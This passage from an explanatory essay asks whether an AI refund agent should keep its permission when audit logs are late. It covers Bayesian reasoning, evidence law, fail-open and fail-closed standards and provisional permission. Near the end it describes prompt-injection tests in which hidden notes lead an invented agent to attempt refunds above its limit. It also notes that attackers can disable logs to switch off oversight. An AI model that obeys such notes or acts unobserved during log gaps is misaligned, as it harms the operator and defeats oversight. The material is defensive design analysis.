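Now suppose the retailer phones the gateway and learns that an outage has delayed every customer's files. Assuming the agent did not cause the outage, this file would have been late whether or not the agent had a fault, so the likelihood ratio is one and the chance of a fault is still 1%. The retailer no longer has a reason for extra suspicion, though it still has not confirmed any refunds. If the gateway instead replies that every other customer's file arrived on time, the retailer should become more suspicious.

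A fault in the agent could delay another company's file if, for example, the agent issued thousands of duplicate refunds and overloaded the gateway's export. Without such a connection, the file is equally likely to be late whether or not the agent is faulty, so its lateness is not evidence of a fault. A late file from the agent itself would usually be more worrying, because a crash could easily stop both the agent's work and its log.

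The estimate also depends heavily on numbers the retailer will not know well. At a 1% fault rate, it will see three or four faulty days a year, so a figure of 40% for late files on faulty days would rest on one or two files. A late file would raise the chance of a fault to only 2% if the true figure were 10%, and to 14% if it were 80%. The rate of late files on sound days matters just as much but is easier to measure. If the gateway were late on only 1% of sound days, a late file would raise the chance of a fault to 29%. A gap in the records is therefore stronger evidence of a fault when the source is rarely late.

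The retailer should also avoid counting one failure several times. By 15:00 six files are overdue. If the retailer multiplied the odds by eight for each file, it would put the probability of a fault above 99.9%. But a single stuck queue would delay all six, so the later files add little to the evidence from the first. A long delay may be stronger evidence than a short one, but to find out, the retailer would have to compare how often long delays occur on sound and faulty days.

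Whether a 7.5% chance of a fault is high enough to stop the refunds depends on the costs of stopping and of carrying on.

### Gaps that depend on their contents

The same reasoning applies when a file arrives with entries missing. Whether the retailer can estimate the error rate among all 400 refunds from the 380 it can see depends on why the other 20 are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard treatment in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976).

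In the simplest case, the connection drops entries by chance. The missing refunds should then resemble the others, apart from random variation. If four of the 380 recorded refunds are wrong, the retailer can expect an error rate of about 1% among the missing 20 as well.

Data are missing at random, in Rubin's sense, if the chance that an entry is missing depends only on information the retailer still has. The name is confusing because the gaps may follow a clear pattern. Suppose the connection was unreliable between 11:00 and noon, and the agent makes more errors during that hour because it is busy. The overall error rate among the surviving entries would be too low. But the retailer can correct for this by estimating the rate for each hour separately, as long as enough entries survive from the bad hour and the losses within that hour are random.

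Data are missing not at random if, even after such corrections, the chance that an entry is missing depends on what the entry would have contained. For example, the gateway's export might fail whenever a refund is unusually large, so the surviving entries would include few large refunds. SWE-agent dropped model replies that contained several tool calls, which probably produced this kind of gap. Someone who deletes the most embarrassing entries also produces this kind of gap, so the gap alone is not evidence of intent.

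The retailer cannot tell from the surviving entries alone whether the data are missing at random. It needs other evidence, such as the cause of the failure, a second record, or the contents of a few recovered entries. Without such evidence, it can calculate only the lowest and highest possible error rates. With four errors among the 380 known refunds, the total number of errors is between four and 24, so the error rate is between 1% and 6%. If the retailer can tolerate 6%, it does not need to know why the entries are missing.

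### Adverse inference in US courts

When evidence is missing, courts can draw an adverse inference, which counts the missing evidence against the party that should have kept or produced it. For electronic evidence, US federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the current text and the rules committee's 2015 explanatory note.

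The rule applies only if a party should have kept the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected, lost it because it failed to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before it may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party.

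The committee's reasoning resembles the calculation for late records. Someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of court presumably expects it to be damaging, but a careless person, even a grossly careless one, could just as easily lose evidence that would have helped them. If careless loss is equally likely whether the evidence is damaging or helpful, the likelihood ratio is one and we learn nothing from the loss about what the evidence contained. The committee therefore rejected earlier decisions that had allowed courts to infer from negligent loss that the evidence was damaging.

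This reasoning isn't conclusive, since people may take more care of records that help them. Courts can also draw an adverse inference to discourage parties from losing evidence. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a state court that hears many business disputes, has its own version of the rule, which allows the inference for reckless as well as intentional loss, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026). Reckless loss is weaker evidence than intentional loss that the contents were bad for the party that lost them, so this version probably relies more on deterrence for its justification.

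In *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware treated two gaps in one person's records differently. Jason Gerstman had sold his businesses, and the buyers sued him and asked for his messages. He admitted that in early 2024 he had deleted texts with a former employee, several months after he had discussed the possibility that the buyers would sue. He admitted this only after his side had told the buyers for months that no texts were missing. His own expert could not recover the texts or determine how many there had been. The judge ordered a presumption that they were unfavourable to him.

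The buyers also found that Gerstman's call logs omitted calls with a competitor on 1, 7 and 20 December 2023 that appeared in the competitor's records. He denied deleting any calls, and the judge found no evidence that he had suppressed them. She refused the inference for the call logs but left the buyers free to ask again. The competitor's records showed that Gerstman's were incomplete but not why, much as the mail gateway's record showed a fourth email but not who sent it.

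The timing of a deletion can be strong evidence of intent. In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2026), a lawyer had filed a brief with four false quotations and denied that AI had written them. On 20 April 2026, the judge ordered him to hand over his ChatGPT history. Three days later he deleted his account, taking a $5.27 refund instead of keeping access until after the deadline. He then told the court that the account "has been deleted" and that he had tried to recover it. The judge found bad faith and inferred that the history would have shown that ChatGPT generated the quotations. For this inference, the judge cited an appeals-court precedent on bad faith, not Rule 37(e).

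*Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, says that if a party knew another law required it to keep certain records and normally did so, its failure to keep them this time may suggest intent. The likelihood ratio applies here too, since a gap is more suspicious in records that a company otherwise keeps well. But according to the committee note, breaching another record-keeping duty does not by itself prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps.

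*Prompts and Production*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats AI logs as clearly covered by Rule 37(e). It advises companies that expect a lawsuit to check whether their AI tools delete conversations automatically and, if necessary, to turn off the deletion or export the data.

### The EU's presumption of defect

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers software as well as physical products. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data.

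Under Article 9, a person who presents a plausible claim can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. According to Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive*, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the available evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The claimant still has to prove the damage, and must also prove the causal link unless the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

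This presumption does not depend on intent. Its purpose, according to the explanatory recitals in the Council of the EU's text, is to give defendants an incentive to disclose evidence. A court can therefore presume a defect without finding that the undisclosed evidence was probably damaging. The defendant bears the risk of the evidence being unknown, but can avoid that risk by producing the log if it is harmless.

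The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their national laws into line. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

A second presumption can apply when a product never kept logs. If a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume a defect. Under the recitals, this includes products that lack a logging function required by law. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* lists the AI Act among the laws whose safety requirements can trigger this presumption. But the Act's logging duties do not begin until December 2027, so they cannot trigger it before then.

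In 2019 the New Technologies Formation, an expert group that advised the European Commission, had proposed a broader rule. It wanted a rebuttable presumption whenever logged information was absent or the victim could not get reasonable access to it. Its example was a collision between two self-driving cars whose software would normally negotiate which went first. If one owner refuses to disclose her car's data, the court presumes that her car told the other to go first and then went anyway. If her car never logged the data, she may still have to pay, but she can recover the money from the manufacturer. The group would have required logging only where it was proportionate. It said that an AI-equipped doll, for example, should not keep logs, because they would record children's conversations.

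### Innocent and convenient losses

To compare the American and European rules, suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who sues the manufacturer. The log for the hour of the accident would show whether the robot's brakes worked, but the pedestrian cannot get it. The reason makes a large difference:

| What happened to the log | US Rule 37(e) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service failed and destroyed it despite reasonable precautions | No measures against the manufacturer | No presumption for non-disclosure, since there is nothing left to disclose |
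| An employee carelessly overwrote it when a lawsuit was already likely | Measures to cure the harm, but no presumption about the contents | Probably the same as for the cloud failure |
| A manager deleted it to keep it out of court | The court may presume that the contents were unfavourable | Unclear if the deletion came before the request for disclosure |
| The manufacturer has it and refuses to disclose it | The rule does not apply, because the log is not lost; other rules do | The court presumes a defect |
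| The robot never kept a log, although safety law required one | The rule does not apply, because there was no log to lose | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of harm |

Both rules protect a manufacturer that loses its log innocently. The American rule handles deliberate deletion better, as long as someone can prove it. Gerstman admitted what he had done, and the lawyer in Alabama left emails as evidence. A manufacturer that quietly lets its software delete old logs on schedule would be harder to catch, although under the committee note, a party that expects a lawsuit may have to interrupt routine deletion.

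The European rule handles a refusal to disclose evidence better, because the pedestrian does not have to prove a motive. But its wording seems to leave a gap for records that are lost or deleted before anyone requests them. If a manager deletes the log the day after the accident, it is no longer "at the defendant's disposal" when the pedestrian asks for it months later, so the manufacturer can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. The directive leaves sanctions for breaching the disclosure duty to national law, and national courts may well refuse to let a defendant benefit from its own deletion.

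In the EU, the pedestrian has one more option, which could help even if the log was lost innocently. A court must presume a defect if technical complexity or a similar obstacle makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. To show that without the log, the pedestrian would need other evidence, such as a witness who saw the robot fail to brake.

Neither rule covers the refund agent's late file. No one is suing, the file may still arrive, and a wrongly refused €90 refund is not damage that the directive covers. The idea behind an adverse inference doesn't fit either, because the gateway is responsible for the delay but the conduct in question is the agent's. If the retailer counted the gap against the agent's vendor, it would penalise a company that could not have prevented it. But if the vendor held the agent's own log and refused to hand it over,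 the refusal would be some evidence that the log was unfavourable, because the vendor could have answered the question at once by sharing it.

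## Should permission stop when the records stop?

The retailer has no reason to blame the agent's vendor for the gateway's late file, but it could still stop the refunds as a precaution. A system fails closed if it stops when a required check is impossible, and fails open if it carries on.

### The argument for failing closed

The argument has four premises:

1. Permission depends on someone being able to check what the system does.
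2. Without the record, nobody can check it.
3. Unchecked conduct carries too much risk.
4. Stopping costs less than that risk.

If all four are true, permission should stop when the record does.

The arguments for stopping are most convincing for a program like HashiCorp's Vault, where companies keep passwords and encryption keys and one stolen key may open many other systems. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault answers no requests when none of its logs can record them, because ignoring a logging failure "opens an avenue for attack". STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must configure system to shut down upon audit failure* (2024) gives a similar reason for halting a Mac, which is that malicious activity could go undetected.

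Vault tries to log each request as it handles it, so a missing entry is obvious immediately. The retailer could not apply the same rule to each refund, because the gateway's file arrives up to an hour after the payment even when the system is working normally.

### Other safeguards and other evidence

Permission seldom depends on checking alone. The retailer tested the agent before deploying it, set a €100 limit, and can probably recover some wrong payments. These safeguards still protect the retailer at 15:00. The retailer also accepts some unchecked conduct every day, because it always has to wait for the next file.

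Someone who favours failing closed can answer that the retailer accepted a gap of about an hour, not seven, and that the limit catches only one kind of fault. A thousand duplicate refunds of €90 would all pass it. Both points seem right, but they support a deadline for the missing file, not a stop as soon as the file is late.

The retailer may also have other evidence. Zhao treats an independent record of every action as only one way to rule out an unrecorded violation. Suppose the agent's log lists €9,300 of refunds since 08:00 and the bank confirms that exactly €9,300 has left the account. A large unlogged refund is then unlikely, although the total doesn't show whether the right customers got the money. If the bank settles payments overnight, the balance won't reflect today's refunds until tomorrow. So the retailer should ask which faults its remaining evidence could reveal, and worry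 about the faults it couldn't.

### Does a late log make the agent riskier?

If an outage has delayed every customer's file, the chance of a fault is still 1%, which the retailer accepted yesterday when it let the agent run.

But the risk also depends on how long a fault would last. Suppose a fault costs €10,000 a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. With hourly files, someone might catch it after an hour, at a cost of about €417. Without them, the fault could last all day and cost the full €10,000. At a 1% chance of a fault, the expected cost rises from about €4 to €100, even though the agent is no more likely to fail. Whether €100 is too much depends on what stopping the agent would cost.

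Even working checks miss violations. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested software that supervises robots. At the settings tested, the software missed 38.7% of violations overall and detected 24.8% of the cases in which a person was too close. A check that misses more violations provides less protection, so less is lost when it fails. Anyone who thinks an unchecked robot is too dangerous to run should probably also have doubts about running one with this software.

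### When stopping does the damage

If a hospital tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency stops because its log has failed, nurses have to rank the patients themselves, and someone with internal bleeding may wait longer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes software that fails closed by default, but acknowledges that this may itself cause failures when time is critical. Windows has a setting that halts the machine when it cannot log security events, and Microsoft's *Audit* warns that the abrupt halt could irreparably damage applications or data.

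The hospital could avoid most of this by restricting the tool instead of stopping it, so that the tool suggests a ranking and a nurse confirms it. This works only if the hospital has enough nurses on duty.

An agent that defends a computer network is a harder case. Its protection matters most during an attack, which is also when an intruder is most likely to disable the logs. If the agent stops whenever its logs stop, the intruder can remove the defence by attacking the logs. Microsoft describes a simple version of this attack, in which an attacker floods a server with security events to force it to shut down.

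The same thing can happen without an attacker. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* explains that a network outage between Vault and its log can stop Vault from answering requests. In the refund case, a gateway in a contract dispute with the retailer could halt the refunds by holding back a file.

If the system fails open, so that the agent keeps its permission when records are late, anyone who can delay the log can make the agent act unobserved, which would help a thief. Someone who wants to cause disruption would prefer a system that fails closed, because delaying the log would then stop the agent. Theft is presumably the bigger worry for a refund agent, and disruption for a hospital tool.

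A second log makes both attacks harder, but not impossible. If one of several logs reports an error, Vault continues with the others. But if a write to one log never finishes, all requests wait until someone clears the blockage. HashiCorp considers this unlikely with a local disk but possible with a log on the network.

### The case for failing open

The retailer gave the agent permission because it passed its tests, and a missing file doesn't change those results or the months it may have worked well since. Stopping the agent is also certain to interrupt its work, but usually prevents no harm. If the chance of a fault is 7.5%, more than 92 of every 100 stops would halt an agent with no fault. When Microsoft lost sign-in logs in September 2024, a customer that suspended sign-ins until the logs were reliable again would have locked out its own staff for more than two weeks.

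When a software update fails halfway, cloud companies generally fail open, according to *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026). A website with the new version on half its servers can still answer requests while the operator decides what to do. But a robot with a half-installed grasping skill may move its arm wrongly, so the paper recommends the opposite default for robots. After any failure, the software should return the robot to the state shown in its log and record that it has done so. Similarly, if the retailer changed the agent's instructions at 07:30, it could go back to yesterday's version, whose refunds it has already checked.

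Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, offers administrators three choices, which Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes:

- In batch mode, it stores log events in a buffer and sends them later. If the buffer overflows, it drops events.
- In blocking mode, each response waits while Kubernetes processes the log event.
- In strict blocking mode, a request fails if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival.

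By default, logs sent to another service use batch mode and logs written to a file use blocking mode. Strict mode applies only if an administrator chooses it.

The main danger of failing open is that the exception becomes permanent. If nothing happens when a log stops, nobody has a pressing reason to repair it. The agent's good history also becomes less informative as the gap grows, because the retailer established that history from the logs. So a sensible fail-open rule needs an alert, someone responsible for the repair and a time limit.

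*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a system that blocks high-risk actions and opens a priority audit case when its safety-checking software does not respond. The system may allow lower-risk actions if it logs them and alerts someone. Repeated failures put the whole system into a reduced mode. The paper demonstrates the design with a prototype but does not test whether it improves outcomes.

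*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) is stricter and calls failing closed the only acceptable default wherever regulation requires the guarantees that the checking software provides. But both papers are about software that approves actions in advance. If that software fails and the agent carries on, nothing enforces the €100 limit. The limit still works when the gateway's file is late, so the case for stopping is considerably weaker for a late log than for a failed approval check.

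### What security standards require

The US standards institute NIST covers failures of audit logging in control AU-5 of its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The control requires an organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time, then take any further actions it has specified. In NIST's examples, the organisation could overwrite the oldest records, shut down the system or stop generating records. It may also decide to do nothing after the alert.

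AU-5 has five optional enhancements. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows which of them belong to NIST's baselines, the starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact:

| Enhancement | What it adds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Storage capacity warning | A warning when log storage reaches a set percentage of its maximum | High |
| 2. Real-time alerts | An alert, typically within seconds, for chosen kinds of failure | High |
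| 3. Traffic thresholds | Rejecting or delaying network traffic that would produce more log data than the system can store | None |
| 4. Shutdown on failure | A full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode, unless another way of logging exists | None |
| 5. Alternate logging | A backup way of logging, which may record less than the main one | None |

Even the high baseline does not require a shutdown. NIST says a logging failure may not be severe enough to justify completely shutting down a system that supports an organisation's core work, and suggests a partial shutdown or reduced mode instead. The exception in the fourth enhancement also allows for other evidence, since an organisation with a second log does not have to stop.

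US defence guidance starts from the opposite default. Stigaview's *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure* requires a computer to shut down when auditing fails, unless availability is "an overriding concern". If availability does take priority, a computer with full log storage keeps recording and overwrites its oldest entries, while one that has lost its connection to a central log server stores its records locally and sends them later. The late gateway file looks most like a lost connection, provided the gateway is still recording payments.

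Windows administrators get conflicting advice about the setting that halts a machine when it cannot log. Microsoft leaves it off by default, and the benchmark in Tenable's *Ensure 'Audit'* recommends keeping it off. However, Microsoft says some security certifications require it to be on. Tarleton State University's *AU-5* allows either overwriting the oldest records or shutting down automatically. Overwriting destroys old evidence to keep the system running, while a shutdown preserves the evidence but stops the work.

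### Costs for the refund agent

The retailer can compare its options by estimating what each would cost. The figures below are invented. A fault costs €10,000 a day, and a full stop costs €500 a day in staff time and lost customers. A restriction, such as having staff approve larger refunds, costs €100 and prevents 80% of the harm. At a 7.5% chance of a fault, the expected daily costs are:

- Run: 0.075 × €10,000 = €750
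- Stop: €500
- Restrict: €100 + 0.2 × €750 = €250

The retailer should restrict the agent, because that costs half as much as stopping it. Stopping costs less than letting the agent run, so a retailer that considered only those two options would stop the refunds. Money lost since 08:00 does not affect the comparison, because none of the options recovers it.

The retailer knows the chance of a fault only roughly, so the table shows the expected costs under the different assumptions in the previous section:

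| Assumption | Chance of a fault | Run | Stop | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outage has delayed every customer's file | 1% | **€100** | €500 | €120 |
| Files are late on 10% of faulty days | 2% | €200 | €500 | **€140** |
| Files are late on 40% of faulty days | 7.5% | €750 | €500 | **€250** |
| Files are late on 80% of faulty days | 14% | €1,400 | €500 | **€380** |
| Files are late on 40% of faulty days but only 1% of sound days | 29% | €2,900 | **€500** | €680 |

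With these costs, running the system is cheapest below 1.25% and stopping it is cheapest above 20%. Restricting it is cheapest anywhere in between, so the retailer does not need a precise estimate. The retailer can also easily lift or tighten a restriction once the file arrives.

The retailer could also take five minutes to phone the gateway and ask whether an outage is affecting every customer. In the earlier example, 535 of 10,000 days had late records. Suppose that general outages caused 400 of those. The agent would be faulty on four of the 400 days (1%) and on 36 of the other 135 (27%). If the retailer lets the agent run during a general outage and stops it otherwise, the average cost is (400 × €100 + 135 × €500) / 535, or about €201. Restricting the agent every time costs €250, so the phone call saves about €49 on average.

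When the retailer restricts the agent, it acts on an unresolved claim. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) recommends that the record of such a decision state what remains unproven. The retailer should note that it acted on a 7.5% chance of a fault and has not found a wrongful refund. Otherwise someone may later mistake the restriction for proof of misconduct.

### Severe harm and uncertain figures

With these costs, the restriction is the cheapest option at 7.5% only if it prevents at least 47% of the harm. Below that, a full stop is cheaper. Requiring approval for refunds above €20 prevents none of the harm if the fault is a stream of duplicate €15 refunds.

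*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, makes a similar distinction. If the possible harm is severe, it requires any restriction to include a control that stops the harm from reaching people. Letting the system serve only 10% of users reduces the scale of the harm but does not prevent it. The control must also operate outside the AI model, and there must be evidence that it works.

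A small chance of a very large loss can change the answer. Suppose each day also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that empties a €2 million account. The expected cost of running rises by €2,000 to €2,750. If the restriction covers only large refunds and small ones could still empty the account, restricting costs €2,250 and the retailer should stop. If the restriction also includes a firm daily cap on total refunds, the cost falls back to roughly €250. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents, so the retailer should test the cap before relying on it.

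Average loss can also be a misleading measure of risk. Srivastava separates expected loss from stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario and can be estimated without a probability. If losing €2 million would bankrupt the retailer, a low expected loss is not enough reason to accept the risk. The same applies to deaths and other irreversible harm, although stopping the hospital tool can cause such harm as well as running it.

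A new agent deserves more caution because its fault rate is less certain. Srivastava calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. After 29 clean trials, the rate could still be almost 10%. If the refund agent had run for only 29 days and its true fault rate were 10%, a late file would raise the chance of a fault to 47%. Restricting the agent would then cost about €1,040, so the retailer should stop it. The 10% rate is close to the worst case the evidence allows rather than the best estimate, but the result suggests a stricter rule for an agent's first months.

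### Incentives to stay silent

The losses described so far are based on the assumption that the rule does not affect whether records arrive. This assumption is reasonable for the gateway's file but not for a log that the agent's vendor controls.

Suppose a vendor's log shows a fault that would cost the vendor €10,000 in compensation, while a missing log would lead only to a day's suspension, costing €500. The vendor saves €9,500 by withholding the log and blaming a storage failure. If there is a 20% chance that the concealment is discovered later, the penalty for it has to exceed €9,500 / 0.2 = €47,500 to make concealment more expensive than honesty on average. If an independent record raises that chance to 95%, the penalty only has to exceed €10,000.

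Customers might punish a silent vendor by assuming the worst, even without a formal penalty. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed when this should happen, according to lecture slides from Duke University (2025). In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the reasoning with students who can choose whether to show an employer their grades. Grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 show theirs, the silent students average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and more students show theirs. This continues until only students with a 2.0 are left, and they do no better by staying silent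 than by showing their grades.

The argument, known as unravelling, assumes that students cannot lie about their grades, that showing them is free, and that the employer knows every student has them. The last assumption often fails for logs, because vendors sometimes lose them by accident and outsiders may not be able to tell.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave two theories of why managers withhold information. In the one that Smith presents, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. In the grades example, let p be the share of students who have no transcript, μ the average grade, and F(T) the share of grades below some threshold T. Students with grades below T stay silent, and the employer values every silent student at

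T = [pμ + (1 − p) F(T) × (average grade below T)] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)]

T is the average grade of everyone who stays silent, including those with no transcript. A student whose grade is exactly T does equally well showing or hiding it. If one student in nine has no transcript, T is 2.5, and a student with a 2.1 gains by staying silent because the employer treats them as a 2.5. T rises to about 2.67 if one student in four has no transcript, and falls to 2.18 if only one in a hundred has none.

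Each accidental loss therefore makes it easier for other vendors to hide bad logs. Backups preserve evidence and also make such hiding harder. Heartbeats help too, because once a heartbeat has included an entry's number, the vendor cannot plausibly claim that the entry never existed.

A vendor may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to bad conduct. Sharing a log takes work because someone has to protect or remove the sensitive data in it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers senders who are unsure what their audience prefers. For example, a log with hundreds of blocked refunds might reassure a customer that the limits work but convince a regulator that the agent is dangerous.

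A vendor that intends to disclose its records may still delay. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) note that a manager deciding whether to release one piece of news must also consider what other news may come. A vendor with a poor morning log might hold it back, hoping that a good afternoon will make the day look better. A separate deadline for each file makes it harder to wait.

Penalties for hiding bad news also change what silence means. In the model in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), the risk of a lawsuit for withholding bad news leads companies to disclose less good news. Silence can then be reassuring, because a company with bad news has a strong reason to report it. Regulators who rely on incident reports need companies to have that reason, and companies have it only if they expect to be caught when they fail to report.

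If an automatic stop depends only on whether the log arrives on time, it can encourage the vendor to send an incomplete log by the deadline. The retailer would need to check the sequence numbers and compare the vendor's log with the gateway's before counting it as received.

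## Provisional permission while evidence is incomplete

Restricting the agent was the retailer's cheapest option at 15:00. But a €20 limit with no end date could stay in force long after the gateway's files arrive, or staff could get used to it and stop asking for the files. Provisional permission addresses both problems by specifying which evidence is still due and when the permission ends.

A complete grant has seven parts, which the retailer might fill in like this:

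| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds of up to €20; staff must approve anything larger |
| Exposure limit | €2,000 of refunds in total |
| Duration | Until 15:00 tomorrow |
| Population | Customers whose returned goods the warehouse has scanned in |
| Named authoriser | The head of payments |
| Evidence still owed | The gateway's files from 09:00 onwards, compared with the agent's log |
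| At expiry | The agent can no longer issue refunds unless the head of payments signs a new grant |

The expiry clause determines who has to act. If the permission lapses automatically, someone who wants the agent to continue must make a case for it, whereas a permission that runs until someone cancels it could become permanent because people were too busy one week to review it. The grant could also name a narrower permission that takes over when the first one lapses, such as the hospital tool's restricted mode, so that the agent doesn't have to stop completely.

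### Waivers, grace periods and pilots

Three other arrangements let a system run without the usual evidence. A waiver removes a requirement, a grace period postpones it, and a pilot limits how many people the system can affect. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used all three in memorandum M-25-21, its April 2025 rules for AI in federal agencies. The strictest rules cover high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

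The grace period gave agencies 365 days to document minimum practices, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment. Until then, a system already in use could keep running at full scale.

To waive a requirement, an agency's chief AI officer must find in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and can revoke it at any time. But the agency does not have to provide further evidence, so a waiver can continue as long as the officer keeps recertifying it.

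Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The exemption doesn't cap the number of users or days, or require a pilot to produce any particular evidence.

Provisional permission sets a deadline, limits what the system can do in the meantime, and requires the holder to provide specific evidence. A waiver can lack all three. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses. In *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), from the news site FedScoop, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and objects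 that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date.

According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the DHS chief AI officer must document the technical and operational reasons for an exception, and cannot make exceptions to the law or to government-wide policy. So a DHS waiver of one of OMB's minimum practices would presumably still need to be recertified every year, but a waiver of the department's own bans might never lapse.

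### Statuses and decisions in R-BED

Srivastava's R-BED method, published in November 2026, keeps the test results, the assessment of the evidence and the decision in separate records, so passing a test does not by itself authorise anything.

Every important claim about the system has one of four statuses:

- **Supported (bounded)**: the evidence is adequate, but only for the versions, population, period and conditions it covers.
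- **Refuted**: the evidence shows that the system violated a required condition, or that a safeguard failed.
- **Unresolved**: the evidence is inadequate in some important way.
- **Not applicable**: someone has explained in writing why the claim doesn't matter here.

"Refuted" means nearly the same as "contradicted", but "unresolved" is broader than "undecidable". It covers missing records as well as tests that were too few, badly designed or not independent enough.

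For a claim about a failure rate, the evaluator has to choose the highest acceptable rate before testing. The claim is supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is no higher than that rate. If there are no failures in n attempts, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 25 attempts that is 13.7%, and for 60 it is 6.0%. If the acceptable rate is 10%, 25 attempts without a failure leave the claim unresolved, while 60 support it.

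The decision itself, which Srivastava calls a disposition, is one of five:

| Disposition | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Operate within stated boundaries on current evidence | The €100 limit applies while files arrive on time |
| Restrict | Operate within explicit limits while evidence is incomplete | The limit is €20 until tomorrow |
| Escalate | Refer the decision upwards, and do nothing beyond what is already authorised | A shift supervisor calls the head of payments |
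| Remediate | Do not extend operation; fix the fault and have it independently retested | Engineers repair the check for duplicates and another team tests it |
| Stop | Withdraw the system, temporarily or for good | The agent issues no refunds |

Restrict, as Srivastava defines it, is provisional permission, because it must have an expiry date. Stop covers both suspending and revoking.

Eight rules govern Deploy and Restrict. Both need an authorisation with a named authoriser, a date and an expiry, and "an expired authorization is no authorization". If the retailer's authorisation expires at 15:00 tomorrow, a refund at 15:01 is unauthorised even if a renewal is pending. The authorisation must also list the conditions that would end it early and the monitoring that would detect them.

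Under another rule, a system cannot have full permission while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. For such harms, neither the system's business owner nor the person in charge of evaluating it can approve it, and the evidence cannot come only from the team that built or runs it. Any remaining risk is recorded as an upper bound or as unknown, never as zero. Insurance against fraud counts as a transfer of risk because it doesn't make fraud less likely.

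Srivastava rates a wrongful refund as moderate and partly reversible, so the rule on severe harm would not apply. But full permission also requires evidence that the system complies with every outright ban. If the retailer bans unauthorised refunds outright, that evidence is the gateway's file.

Taken literally, this rule would never give the agent full permission, because the latest refunds are always unconfirmed. The retailer could instead allow for the normal delay and claim only that there were no unauthorised refunds up to two hours ago. On an ordinary day the gateway's files support that claim. In this case, the files available at 15:00 confirm refunds only up to 08:00, so the claim is unresolved and the retailer can grant at most restricted permission.

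### A pilot with 5% of the traffic

Srivastava demonstrates the rules on an invented refund agent similar to the retailer's. The testers hide instructions in 20 notes that the agent reads, and in three cases it tries to issue a refund above its limit. These attempts refute the claim that a note cannot override the refund policy. The testers also force 25 over-limit refund requests. None of the payments goes through, but 25 attempts are too few to meet the 10% threshold. The agent may run only in a sandbox, a test environment where it cannot move real money.

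Engineers then add a check on the server that the model cannot influence. An independent reviewer forces 60 attempts at over-limit refunds and 60 attempts to open another customer's account, and all of them fail. The hidden notes still cause the agent to request refunds, but the server blocks the payments. The agent moves on to a 30-day pilot with 5% of customer tickets, which ends early if an over-limit refund is completed, a monitoring drill fails, or anyone changes the version of the model, the tools or the authorisation service.

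The agent still cannot have full permission because there is no evidence from real payments that it never completes an unauthorised refund. The pilot could supply that evidence if the payment records arrive.

Srivastava considers the pilot acceptable because of the server's checks, not because it is limited to 5% of tickets. In an invented example, an agent without those checks would handle 10,000 tickets a month at full scale and show customers someone else's details in 1% of them, or about 100 times. At 5%, it would handle 500 tickets and leak details about five times, and the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. Those leaks could not be undone. A server that lets each customer see only their own account prevents them at any scale.

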